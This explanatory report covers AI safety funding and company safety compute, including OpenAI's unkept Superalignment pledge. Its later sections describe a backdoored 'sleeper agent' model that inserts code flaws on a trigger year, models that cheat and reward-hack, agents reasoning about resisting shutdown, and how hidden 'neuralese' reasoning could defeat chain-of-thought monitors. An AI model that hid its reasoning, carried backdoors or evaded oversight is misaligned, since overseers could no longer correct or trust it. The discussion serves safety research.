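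The $554 million total is also surprisingly large for a field of this size. McAleese's count falls to about 894 people without the staff of the four frontier developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, so the total is about $620,000 per person. That figure is high partly because some grants cover several years and some pay for computing power or trainees, but it also supports the suspicion that the count misses many people.

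### What governments give

The UK appears to spend more on AI safety than any other government. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has had about £66 million ($88 million) a year for grants and its own research and testing.

AISI's best-known grant programme, the Alignment Project, started in July 2025 with £15 million, which included computing power from Amazon and Anthropic and venture capital for start-ups (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). By February 2026 the total was over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 per project (Capacity, *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026). AISI has closed applications and thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 (AISI, *The Alignment Project*). There is also a smaller fund of £5 million, which opened with grants of up to £200,000 for research on misuse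 and the protection of critical systems (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*).

Only part of the Alignment Project's £27 million is government money. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. The UK government's page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, also lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two other British public bodies among the funders. Adding the £27 million to the budgets of AISI, Schmidt Sciences and OpenAI could therefore count some of the money twice.

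One of those British bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has set aside £59 million over several years for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to produce mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small sum for the country where most frontier developers are based. The European AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for outside technical help with safety.

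These amounts average roughly $130 million a year over the years they cover. Science agencies and institutes in other countries also pay for some safety research, though it is hard to separate from their other spending. Adding a little for them brings the total to perhaps $150 million a year, about a quarter of what philanthropists gave in 2025.

### What companies disclose

Frontier developers publish much less about their safety budgets than foundations publish about their grants. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is the most detailed look so far at a frontier developer's finances. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). But this figure groups costs by what Anthropic bought, so investors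 can't tell from it how much of the computing was for making models safer.

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original version of the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This may partly reflect the audience, since few companies would emphasise to investors how much profit they might give up, but it still makes the filing a poor place to look for a safety budget.

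Other figures allow a rough estimate. Most of the first-half compute bill went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic has separately estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute during one week in July, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If two thirds of the bill was for R&D and the week was typical, Anthropic spent about $360 million on computing for safety in six months:

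$8.945 billion × 2/3 × 0.06 = $0.36 billion

Together, the philanthropists in the table gave an average of $277 million per half-year in 2025. A single company may already spend more on safety than all of them did, even excluding its safety researchers' pay. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since it depends on one week and on Anthropic's own definition of safety, but even half as much would be significant.

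Companies do announce some of their spending outside their own laboratories. The largest recent promise was OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). OpenAI will provide AI tools, training and technical help to organisations that run essential services, starting in the US. This may well prevent harm, but it isn't a research budget. If OpenAI values its tools at the price customers pay, the commitment will also cost the company less than $1 billion. For comparison, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, 2026).

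### What capability costs

Capability spending has three main parts, which people often combine: research and training, service to customers, and the construction of data centres.

Before the filing, outsiders had to estimate even Anthropic's total spending. Epoch AI used projections reported by The Information of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss for 2025, which together imply $9.7 billion in spending. About $6.8 billion of that was for compute, according to Awesome Capital's (2026) summary of Epoch's figures. Compute was also the largest cost at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and made up between 57% and 70% of spending across the three companies. At Z.ai, R&D compute alone made up 58%. Salaries are therefore a small part of the cost of capability research.

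Anthropic's spending has grown enormously since then. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and nearly $10 billion in the third. But its computing power grew by less than its spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that about $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under long contracts.

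OpenAI is larger still. According to Epoch AI, its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Adding the two companies' spending together is a little misleading, because they have accounted differently for sales of their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic counts all of the revenue from those sales and pays for the computing. Until 2026 OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The same cloud sales would therefore have added more to Anthropic's compute bill than to OpenAI's.

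Companies other than Anthropic do most of the construction spending. Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, which Tully found surprisingly small. The largest cloud and internet companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of that is for future capacity, such as power contracts, and for maintaining what they already have.

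Adding the cost of building data centres to Anthropic's compute bill would count the same chips twice. Suppose Amazon spends $1 billion on chips, which it records as capital spending, and rents them to Anthropic for $300 million a year, which Anthropic records as compute costs. The division between construction spending and Anthropic's compute bill is also changing, because in some new data centres Anthropic itself is buying the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80% of the cost.

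Anthropic's future commitments are even larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts them at $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. They cover about two decades, so comparing the total with a single year of safety grants would make the gap look about twenty times as wide as it is.

### Three ratios from one safety figure

People quote ratios of capability spending to safety spending from about 100 to 1 to 10,000 to 1. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, often cites 2,000 to 1, which he attributes to Stuart Russell. As with shares of staff, the ratio depends on what counts as capability spending and what counts as safety spending.

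A reasonable estimate of safety spending outside the companies in 2026 is about $2 billion, with $1.8 billion from philanthropists and about $150 million from governments. Anthropic's compute bill for the year will be about $29 billion if the fourth quarter costs as much as the third. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to about $79 billion. If both companies spend two thirds of that on R&D, as Anthropic roughly did in the first half of the year, their R&D compute will cost about $53 billion.

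| Capability total for 2026 | Amount | Ratio to $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute at Anthropic and OpenAI | $53 billion | 26 to 1 |
| All compute at Anthropic and OpenAI | $79 billion | 40 to 1 |
| AI infrastructure spending by the largest cloud and internet companies | $700 billion | 350 to 1 |

The 26 to 1 ratio compares spending on research and training at two leading developers with spending on independent safety work. It is the best of the three for judging whether outsiders can keep up with what those developers invent, though it leaves out every other developer. The 40 to 1 ratio adds the cost of running models for customers, so it is better for comparing safety with the whole frontier AI business. The 350 to 1 ratio compares what society spends on building the physical capacity for AI with what it spends on AI safety. It is a poor measure of research spending because much of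 that capacity will run advertising systems and ordinary business software.

All but the last of these ratios are below the range people usually quote, mainly because expected safety funding for 2026 is much larger than in previous years. Philanthropists and governments spent about $700 million on safety in 2025. Dividing the same three capability totals by that gives 75, 113 and 1,000 to 1. These ratios mix two years, which is an easy mistake because chip figures are often forecasts for the current year, while grant figures usually come from the year before.

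A narrower definition of safety raises the ratio further. Dividing $700 billion by the $310 million that may have gone to technical research in 2025 gives about 2,300 to 1, close to the figure Harris cites. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 would require safety spending of only $70 million, which is less than AISI's annual budget. That could be a fair estimate of spending on one kind of technical research, but it is far too low for safety as a whole.

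Including the companies' own safety work has the opposite effect. If OpenAI and Anthropic both used 6% of their R&D compute for safety, that compute would be worth about $3.2 billion. Counting it as safety instead of capability changes the first ratio to $49.5 billion for capability and $5.2 billion for safety, or slightly less than 10 to 1. The share of compute that the companies use for safety is the biggest source of uncertainty in the comparison with R&D. They could publish it but mostly don't, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its share is close to 6%.

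### Whether safety funding is catching up

If the forecasts are right, philanthropic funding for AI safety will grow 3.2-fold in 2026. Compute spending is growing about as fast at OpenAI, where it triples each year, and a little faster at Anthropic, where it quadruples. Safety funding would therefore stay at about the same ratio to the two companies' compute spending, but the gap in dollars would get much wider. Hypothetically, if safety funding grew from $1 billion to $3 billion while compute spending grew from $30 billion to $90 billion, the gap would triple.

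The longer trend is less encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026 its annual rate was close to $40 billion, about 90 times as much. Philanthropic funding for safety has certainly not grown that much over the same period.

The growth in safety funding also depends on a few funders. Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for 92% of the increase expected in 2026. Coefficient's giving to all causes rose by over 50% in 2025, and Longview's AI giving more than doubled. But the OpenAI Foundation has hardly any record of safety grants, and a change in its plans could remove a fifth of the expected increase.

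### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient provided 72% of the philanthropic money in 2025. It has directed about $7 billion to all causes since 2014, and TNW reports that the money came overwhelmingly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient has been trying to rely less on them, and in 2025 it more than doubled the amount it directed from other donors. But most of the field would still have to look for new funding if Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest in AI.

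The FTX Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, committed about $160 million in 2022 to AI safety and other causes. When his exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and many grantees never got the money they were promised.

The donors' wealth is also becoming more closely tied to AI companies. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, made his first at Skype. But both were early investors in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. Much more such money may follow. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At a $2 trillion valuation, the 5% would be worth about $100 billion, according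 to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the two listings will create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors paid out 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion, and 5% of that would match everything philanthropists are likely to give to AI safety in 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, which is more than the 2026 total in the funders' table. However, most of these donors haven't said what share will go to AI safety, and it is uncertain whether the field could use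 so much money well.

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI shares fell by half, so would the value of a pledge of those shares, and safety organisations might have to dismiss people just when struggling companies were cutting their own safety staff. But the connection also has an advantage. AI will probably advance more slowly if AI companies do badly, so safety funding would shrink when the research is less urgent and grow when it is most needed. This only helps if donors give quickly, since a foundation that spreads its money over decades may miss the years that matter.

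The other worry is a conflict of interest. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares may not want to pay for a campaign to stop companies like Anthropic from training larger models. Tallinn is a counterexample, because he wants his fund to support speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, any of which could make his investments less valuable. But one donor's behaviour doesn't show how others will act, and outsiders rarely hear about grants a foundation decided not to make.

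Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that creating guardrails for AI is a natural role for philanthropy, partly because one doesn't necessarily want companies to regulate themselves. Yet Semafor expects most of the new money to pass through the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient, which it calls a favourite of Anthropic executives. Nearly all the large grants available to organisations that want to criticise Anthropic or OpenAI could then come from those companies' shares. Governments are the obvious alternative, but their $150 million a year would be less than a tenth of outside safety funding in 2026, and both companies contribute to Britain's main alignment programme.

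## Computing power for safety inside companies

Safety researchers at a frontier developer don't have to raise money from donors, but most need chips, and the company's leaders decide how many they get. In 2023 OpenAI promised to give research on controlling superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power the company had at the time, but people familiar with that research say OpenAI never did. In 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much computing power its safety work uses.

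### Why compute may show priorities better

A company can employ a hundred safety researchers but give them too few chips to test their ideas. A headcount wouldn't reveal the shortage, and a list of papers might not for a year or more. Chips are scarce at every frontier developer, so using them for safety experiments leaves fewer for training runs. How a company divides its chips therefore reflects what it chose when the two kinds of work conflicted. This division should also be easier to check than most other evidence. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

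To estimate how much a shortage of chips slows research, one can borrow a formula for progress in AI software. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes it from Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher:

progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. If a team keeps all its staff but loses 90% of its compute, its progress falls to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of what it was. Tadepalli uses the formula to argue that AI labour caused less than half of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, rather than the 80% METR estimated, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to add R&D compute. If that is right, a measure of research effort that ignores compute leaves out much of what drives progress.

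The formula describes capability research, however, and safety research varies more in how much compute it needs. Theorists need very little, and interviewing biologists about which steps in making a weapon are hardest, or writing a plan for responding to the theft of a model, takes only a laptop. A company could double its work of this kind without visibly changing safety's share of compute. The share can also fall without any loss of safety work, for example if a safety team learns to run the same tests on half as many chips and gives the rest back.

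### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, and gave it four years to reach its goal. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the company's promise to give the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The promise didn't include any share of the compute that OpenAI would secure later.

The promised fifth became a much smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has disclosed that it used about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, which is 7% of the 2024 figure and 2% of the 2025 figure. The promised amount may have been larger, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet installed. But newer chips do more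 computing per watt, so the share of compute would have shrunk faster than the share of power. OpenAI could probably have kept its promise in full while giving the team only a few percent of its compute by the end of 2025.

The timing was unclear too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1 to 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, nobody could have shown that OpenAI was behind schedule before the fourth year began in July 2026.

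About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. It received far less through OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2%. This second-hand figure fits what Kahn's sources said.

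The team published an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023. That month Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to fire Sam Altman, and Altman then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If the five sources are right, the team's compute depended more on Sutskever's standing than on the pledge, but if the problems did exist from the start, OpenAI may never have made a serious plan to provide the promised compute.

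All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment. But Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general rather than to one team. The original announcement is slightly ambiguous, because it promised the compute to "this effort" in a sentence that also mentioned the new team. Under OpenAI's interpretation, safety tests of its next product could count towards the 20%, and outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise.

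When Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four years, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Bloomberg reported that their work would become part of the company's broader research, according to Goldman (2024). Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike by describing an approach that put more emphasis on testing models still in development. Such tests can use a lot of compute, but that compute is harder to separate from what a company would use to develop its products anyway.

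### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how it divides its compute, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development. In the week of July 13–20, about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work and about 12% went to AI-driven research, according to EconoTimes. These categories may overlap, since AI agents can run safety experiments.

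A share of compute can differ a good deal from a share of the work. By another measure in the same disclosure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). That is more than twice the 12% of compute that AI-driven research used, though the 26% is from August and the two measures may define AI's role differently. Safety's share of Anthropic's research could likewise be well above or below 6%.

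EconoTimes doesn't report how Anthropic decided which work counted as safety, and a different definition could easily change the result. Suppose post-training used 20% of R&D compute and a fifth of that went to teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the 6% figure excludes that training, including it would raise safety's share to 10%.

The 6% is also a share of R&D compute only. If R&D took two thirds of Anthropic's compute, which fits what Downing reported for the first half of 2026, safety research used about 4% of the total in the July week. That figure presumably excludes the filters that check customers' requests.

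Anthropic's figure covers only one week, which may not be typical. Suppose a company gives safety 5% of its R&D compute for twelve weeks and 18% in the thirteenth, when it is testing a model before release. The average for the quarter is 6%, but the share isn't 6% in any single week. Anthropic's figure is good evidence that safety used less than a fifth of its R&D compute that week, at least by Anthropic's own definition, but it can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

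Comparable figures from other developers are hard to find, so it is unclear whether 6% is high or low for the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining losses, a kind of data that Kaplan notes laboratories rarely share. But these losses don't show how much effort goes into safety, because a company could reach the same loss with a large safety programme or none.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of a fixed amount of computing power, which may be less than Anthropic's safety researchers already have. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If two thirds of that went to R&D and safety got 6% of the R&D share, safety would have had 0.056 gigawatts. OpenAI's whole pledge would come to 0.04 gigawatts if its 2023 capacity is the right base.

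Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic could check the sorting rules as well as the arithmetic, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the company has begun working with some. It is less certain how much they could tell the public. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove details that could help other developers move faster. A single percentage for safety would help competitors much less than a description of a training method, so it should be one of the easier findings to publish.

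### A proposal for audited disclosures

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed a more thorough system in November 2026. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use all their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and that an independent auditor verify the reports. This is partly a way to enforce caps on capability research, but the disclosures would be useful without any cap.

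Each company would start by logging everything its chips do. For every job, the log would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who was responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the data sets, and any AI agents or further jobs they started. For customers' use of a model, it would record the number of tokens, whether the conversation is used for training, and a transcript unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

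The company would then convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips equals about 2.5 H100s. If a safety team uses 100 hours on H100s while other researchers use 900 hours on GB200s, the safety team uses 10% of the hours but only about 4% of the compute.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Work on human feedback that made a model both more helpful and less harmful would therefore count as capability research. This rule is stricter than sorting by stated aim and would probably lower Anthropic's 6%. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define the boundary precisely and that there are many edge cases.

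They illustrate the result with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Illustrative share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

None of these percentages is an estimate for a real developer. Other R&D makes up 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D, or 5.9%. That is close to Anthropic's figure, but the "other R&D" category includes any research that adds little to capability, whether or not it is about safety.

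Along with the shares, the company would publish its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If the draws are independent, a project that uses a tenth of the non-capability compute has a 96% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9^30). Outsiders could then judge whether the largest of these projects are classified correctly, and the company wouldn't have to describe its secret capability research.

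Companies might still misreport, since one under pressure to look careful has a reason to understate its capability work. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal consequences. They suggest putting them first in the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, requires from large developers, and later in financial filings or under dedicated regulation. They think their basic method couldn't withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 4% that their hypothetical company uses for other R&D. The audit would then be much better at confirming a large cut in capability research than at measuring a small safety programme.

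In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. The log seems worth having even if the details change, because a company can hardly check its own figures without one.

### A constant share of a growing total

Even a well-audited percentage doesn't show how much compute safety gets unless the total is also reported. If a developer always gives safety 6% of its R&D compute, and that compute quadruples from 100,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, the amount for safety rises from 6,000 to 24,000 while the percentage stays the same. Growth this fast is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, rose from about 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025.

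| R&D compute, in H100-equivalents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Safety, at 6% | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Everything else | 94,000 | 376,000 |
| Gap between the last two | 88,000 | 352,000 |

If a developer gives safety 6% of its computing power and grows from 100,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, safety gains 18,000 and everything else gains 282,000. The gap between them quadruples, from 88,000 to 352,000, although the ratio stays at about 16 to 1. To keep the gap at 88,000, the developer would have to raise safety's share to 39%. If it had instead promised safety a fixed 6,000, as OpenAI promised a fixed amount in 2023, safety's share would fall to 1.5%.

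How much the extra 18,000 helps safety research depends on what the team studies. If the developer's new model takes four times as much compute to run, and every experiment has to use that model, the safety team can do only as many experiments as before. If the team can work out a method on small models and then apply it to the large one, it benefits from most of the extra compute. The team also needs enough people to use the compute. By Greenblatt's formula, four times the compute with the same labour gives only about 1.9 times the progress.

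## Which kinds of AI safety research studies

Most AI safety research now studies large language models, which also get most of the money for capability research. Until about 2016, much of the field studied ideal agents that nobody knew how to build, and for a few years after that it studied programs that played games or moved simulated robots. The current overlap with capability research is useful if language models, or something much like them, become AGI. If another approach produces AGI first, much of the value of current safety research will depend on which of its methods still work.

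### From ideal agents to language models

In the 2000s nobody knew which methods would produce advanced AI, so safety researchers asked what any very capable agent would do. Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made this kind of reasoning famous.

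At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's colleagues tried to turn AI safety into a mathematical subject, which they called agent foundations. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would leave an agent willing to be shut down. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 points, and its designers add a reward for shutting down when someone presses a button. If the reward is less than 10, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it is more, the agent has a reason to get someone to press it. A reward of exactly 10 removes both reasons, but leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues didn't find a solution that met all their requirements.

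"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo's win at Go, and drew attention to systems that learn by trial and error. Researchers could now watch such systems go wrong, as when a program that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race. DeepMind's "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) offered small puzzles for testing agents for such faults. In the first work on human feedback, also from this period, researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements.

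GPT-3 turned the field towards language models in 2020. Anthropic's "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) proposed studying alignment in a chatbot. Its "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", from the same month, took a style of interpretability research that had mostly dealt with image networks and extended it to language models. Not everyone had made the shift by 2023, when Leopold Aschenbrenner complained in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models".

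Researchers have since begun to study some of the old questions experimentally. Theorists had worried for years that an AI might behave well only until it had an opportunity to misbehave, but they had no system in which to study this. For "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a language model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior.

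### Whether money leads or follows

A 2026 dataset lists 323 events in the field's history, with grants and yearly counts of preprints by topic. Its compiler concludes that money and research attention rarely move together and that one tends to lag the other by years. Only the first of these claims is well supported.

Interpretability seems to attract far more attention than money. The number of preprints rose more than ninefold between 2021 and 2025, while all the grants labelled as interpretability total about $1 million. But that total excludes what companies such as Anthropic spend on their own interpretability teams, as well as investment, such as the $50 million that the interpretability start-up Goodfire raised in a single funding round.

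The dataset wrongly makes it look as if funding for AI control, which tries to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, came before the research. Redwood Research received about $25 million from its main donor between 2021 and 2023, before there were many papers on control. The dataset labels this money as control funding because the organisation later became known for that work. But Redwood spent much of that period on interpretability and on training models to withstand attacks, and only set out its control agenda in 2023.

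Evaluations are a better example of funding following research. The group now called METR began testing models for dangerous abilities in 2022, and nearly all of the $97 million in recorded grants for evaluations came in 2024 and 2025, mostly from governments.

Across the field, the number of safety preprints rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, while Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety fell from $82 million in 2021 to between $28 million and $50 million in 2024. A simpler explanation than a delay of several years between grants and papers is that other people paid for most of the new research. In the conference tracker's data, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that its creators could check. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside the specialist field,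 many of whom were presumably already working on language models.

### What researchers study now

The conference tracker divides its 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 by topic:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find faults) | 286 | 12% |
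| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Everything else | 142 | 6% |

Stephen McAleese's 2025 count of the field's staff gives a similar figure for agent foundations, with about 8 of 620 technical full-time equivalents (1.3%). The figures for other topics differ more. Organisations that mainly do evaluations have 100 of the 620 (16%), although tests of dangerous capabilities make up only 2% of the papers. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute mostly publish reports on particular models, and these rarely go to conferences. Control probably looks tiny in the table for the same reason.

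Only one person in McAleese's count, Steven Byrnes, works on the safety of brain-like AGI. He thinks a future system will probably learn more like the human cortex does. Byrnes (2025) guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that over 95% of people in AI safety see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. The count is consistent with his guess, though it records what people work on rather than what they expect.

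### What each method needs from the system

Safety methods differ in how much they depend on the design of today's models. Some require the model to reason in words that people can read. Others require access to its activations, the numbers that pass through the network. Many only require observing what the system does.

Reading a model's reasoning is the least secure of these. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works at all. Inside a transformer, information only moves forward from layer to layer, so a model with 100 layers can do at most about 100 steps of thinking in a row before it writes the next token. To think for longer, it has to write something down and read it back in at the first layer. Difficult plans therefore have to pass through the text, and models that cheat have often written things like "Let's hack" there. Models may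 also reason aloud when they don't need to, but training could change that.

Korbak and colleagues warned that new architectures might remove the need for models to write out their reasoning. One such design, recurrent depth, sends information through some layers several times before the model writes each token. If 50 of a model's 100 layers run ten times each, the model can do 550 steps per token instead of 100.

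In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved GPT-6 Astra with a technique that also makes the model reveal less of its thinking. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in numbers instead of words. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls the safety benefit of written reasoning accidental, since developers introduced written reasoning to make models more capable. They have the same reason to drop it if something else works better.

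Astra still writes out some of its reasoning, and OpenAI still monitors it. But the trend extends beyond a rumour about one model. On December 2, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the models the institute tested before release.

Methods that use activations may hold up better. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared small models that reasoned in words with models that reasoned in a few lists of numbers. The experiment went as follows:

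1. They gave each model a mathematics or common-sense question twice, once normally and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020".
2. They recorded that a model had relied on the hint if its answer changed to match it.
3. They gave various monitors only the output or activations from the version with the hint, and asked them to detect when the model had relied on it.

The hints were always correct, because a monitor could usually have told from the answer alone that a model had used a wrong hint. Some of the models didn't rely on hints at first, so the researchers trained them to do so.

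The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small program trained to detect reliance on the hint from the model's activations while the model wrote its answer. It worked about as well whether or not the model had reasoned in words. Monitors that read the text could match it on mathematics, because the written calculation often gave a different number from the model's answer. They did worse on common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. Translating the hidden reasoning back into words helped with mathematics but not with common sense.

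This is encouraging, but the models had only about a billion parameters, and relying on a hint is much simpler than planning a theft over several days. The researchers could also label thousands of examples by removing the hint and asking again, but nobody has an equally easy way to collect examples of a model plotting against its developers.

Nobody has tested most of these methods on the rival approaches, so the first two columns below are informed guesses:

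| What the method needs | World models | Brain-like learning | Language models that reason without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Lost, unless the system includes a language model | Probably lost | Mostly lost |
| Activations | Usable, but harder to label | Usable, but soon out of date | Usable |
| Observed behaviour | Usable, but slow for robots | Usable, but soon out of date | Usable, but may miss hidden plans |

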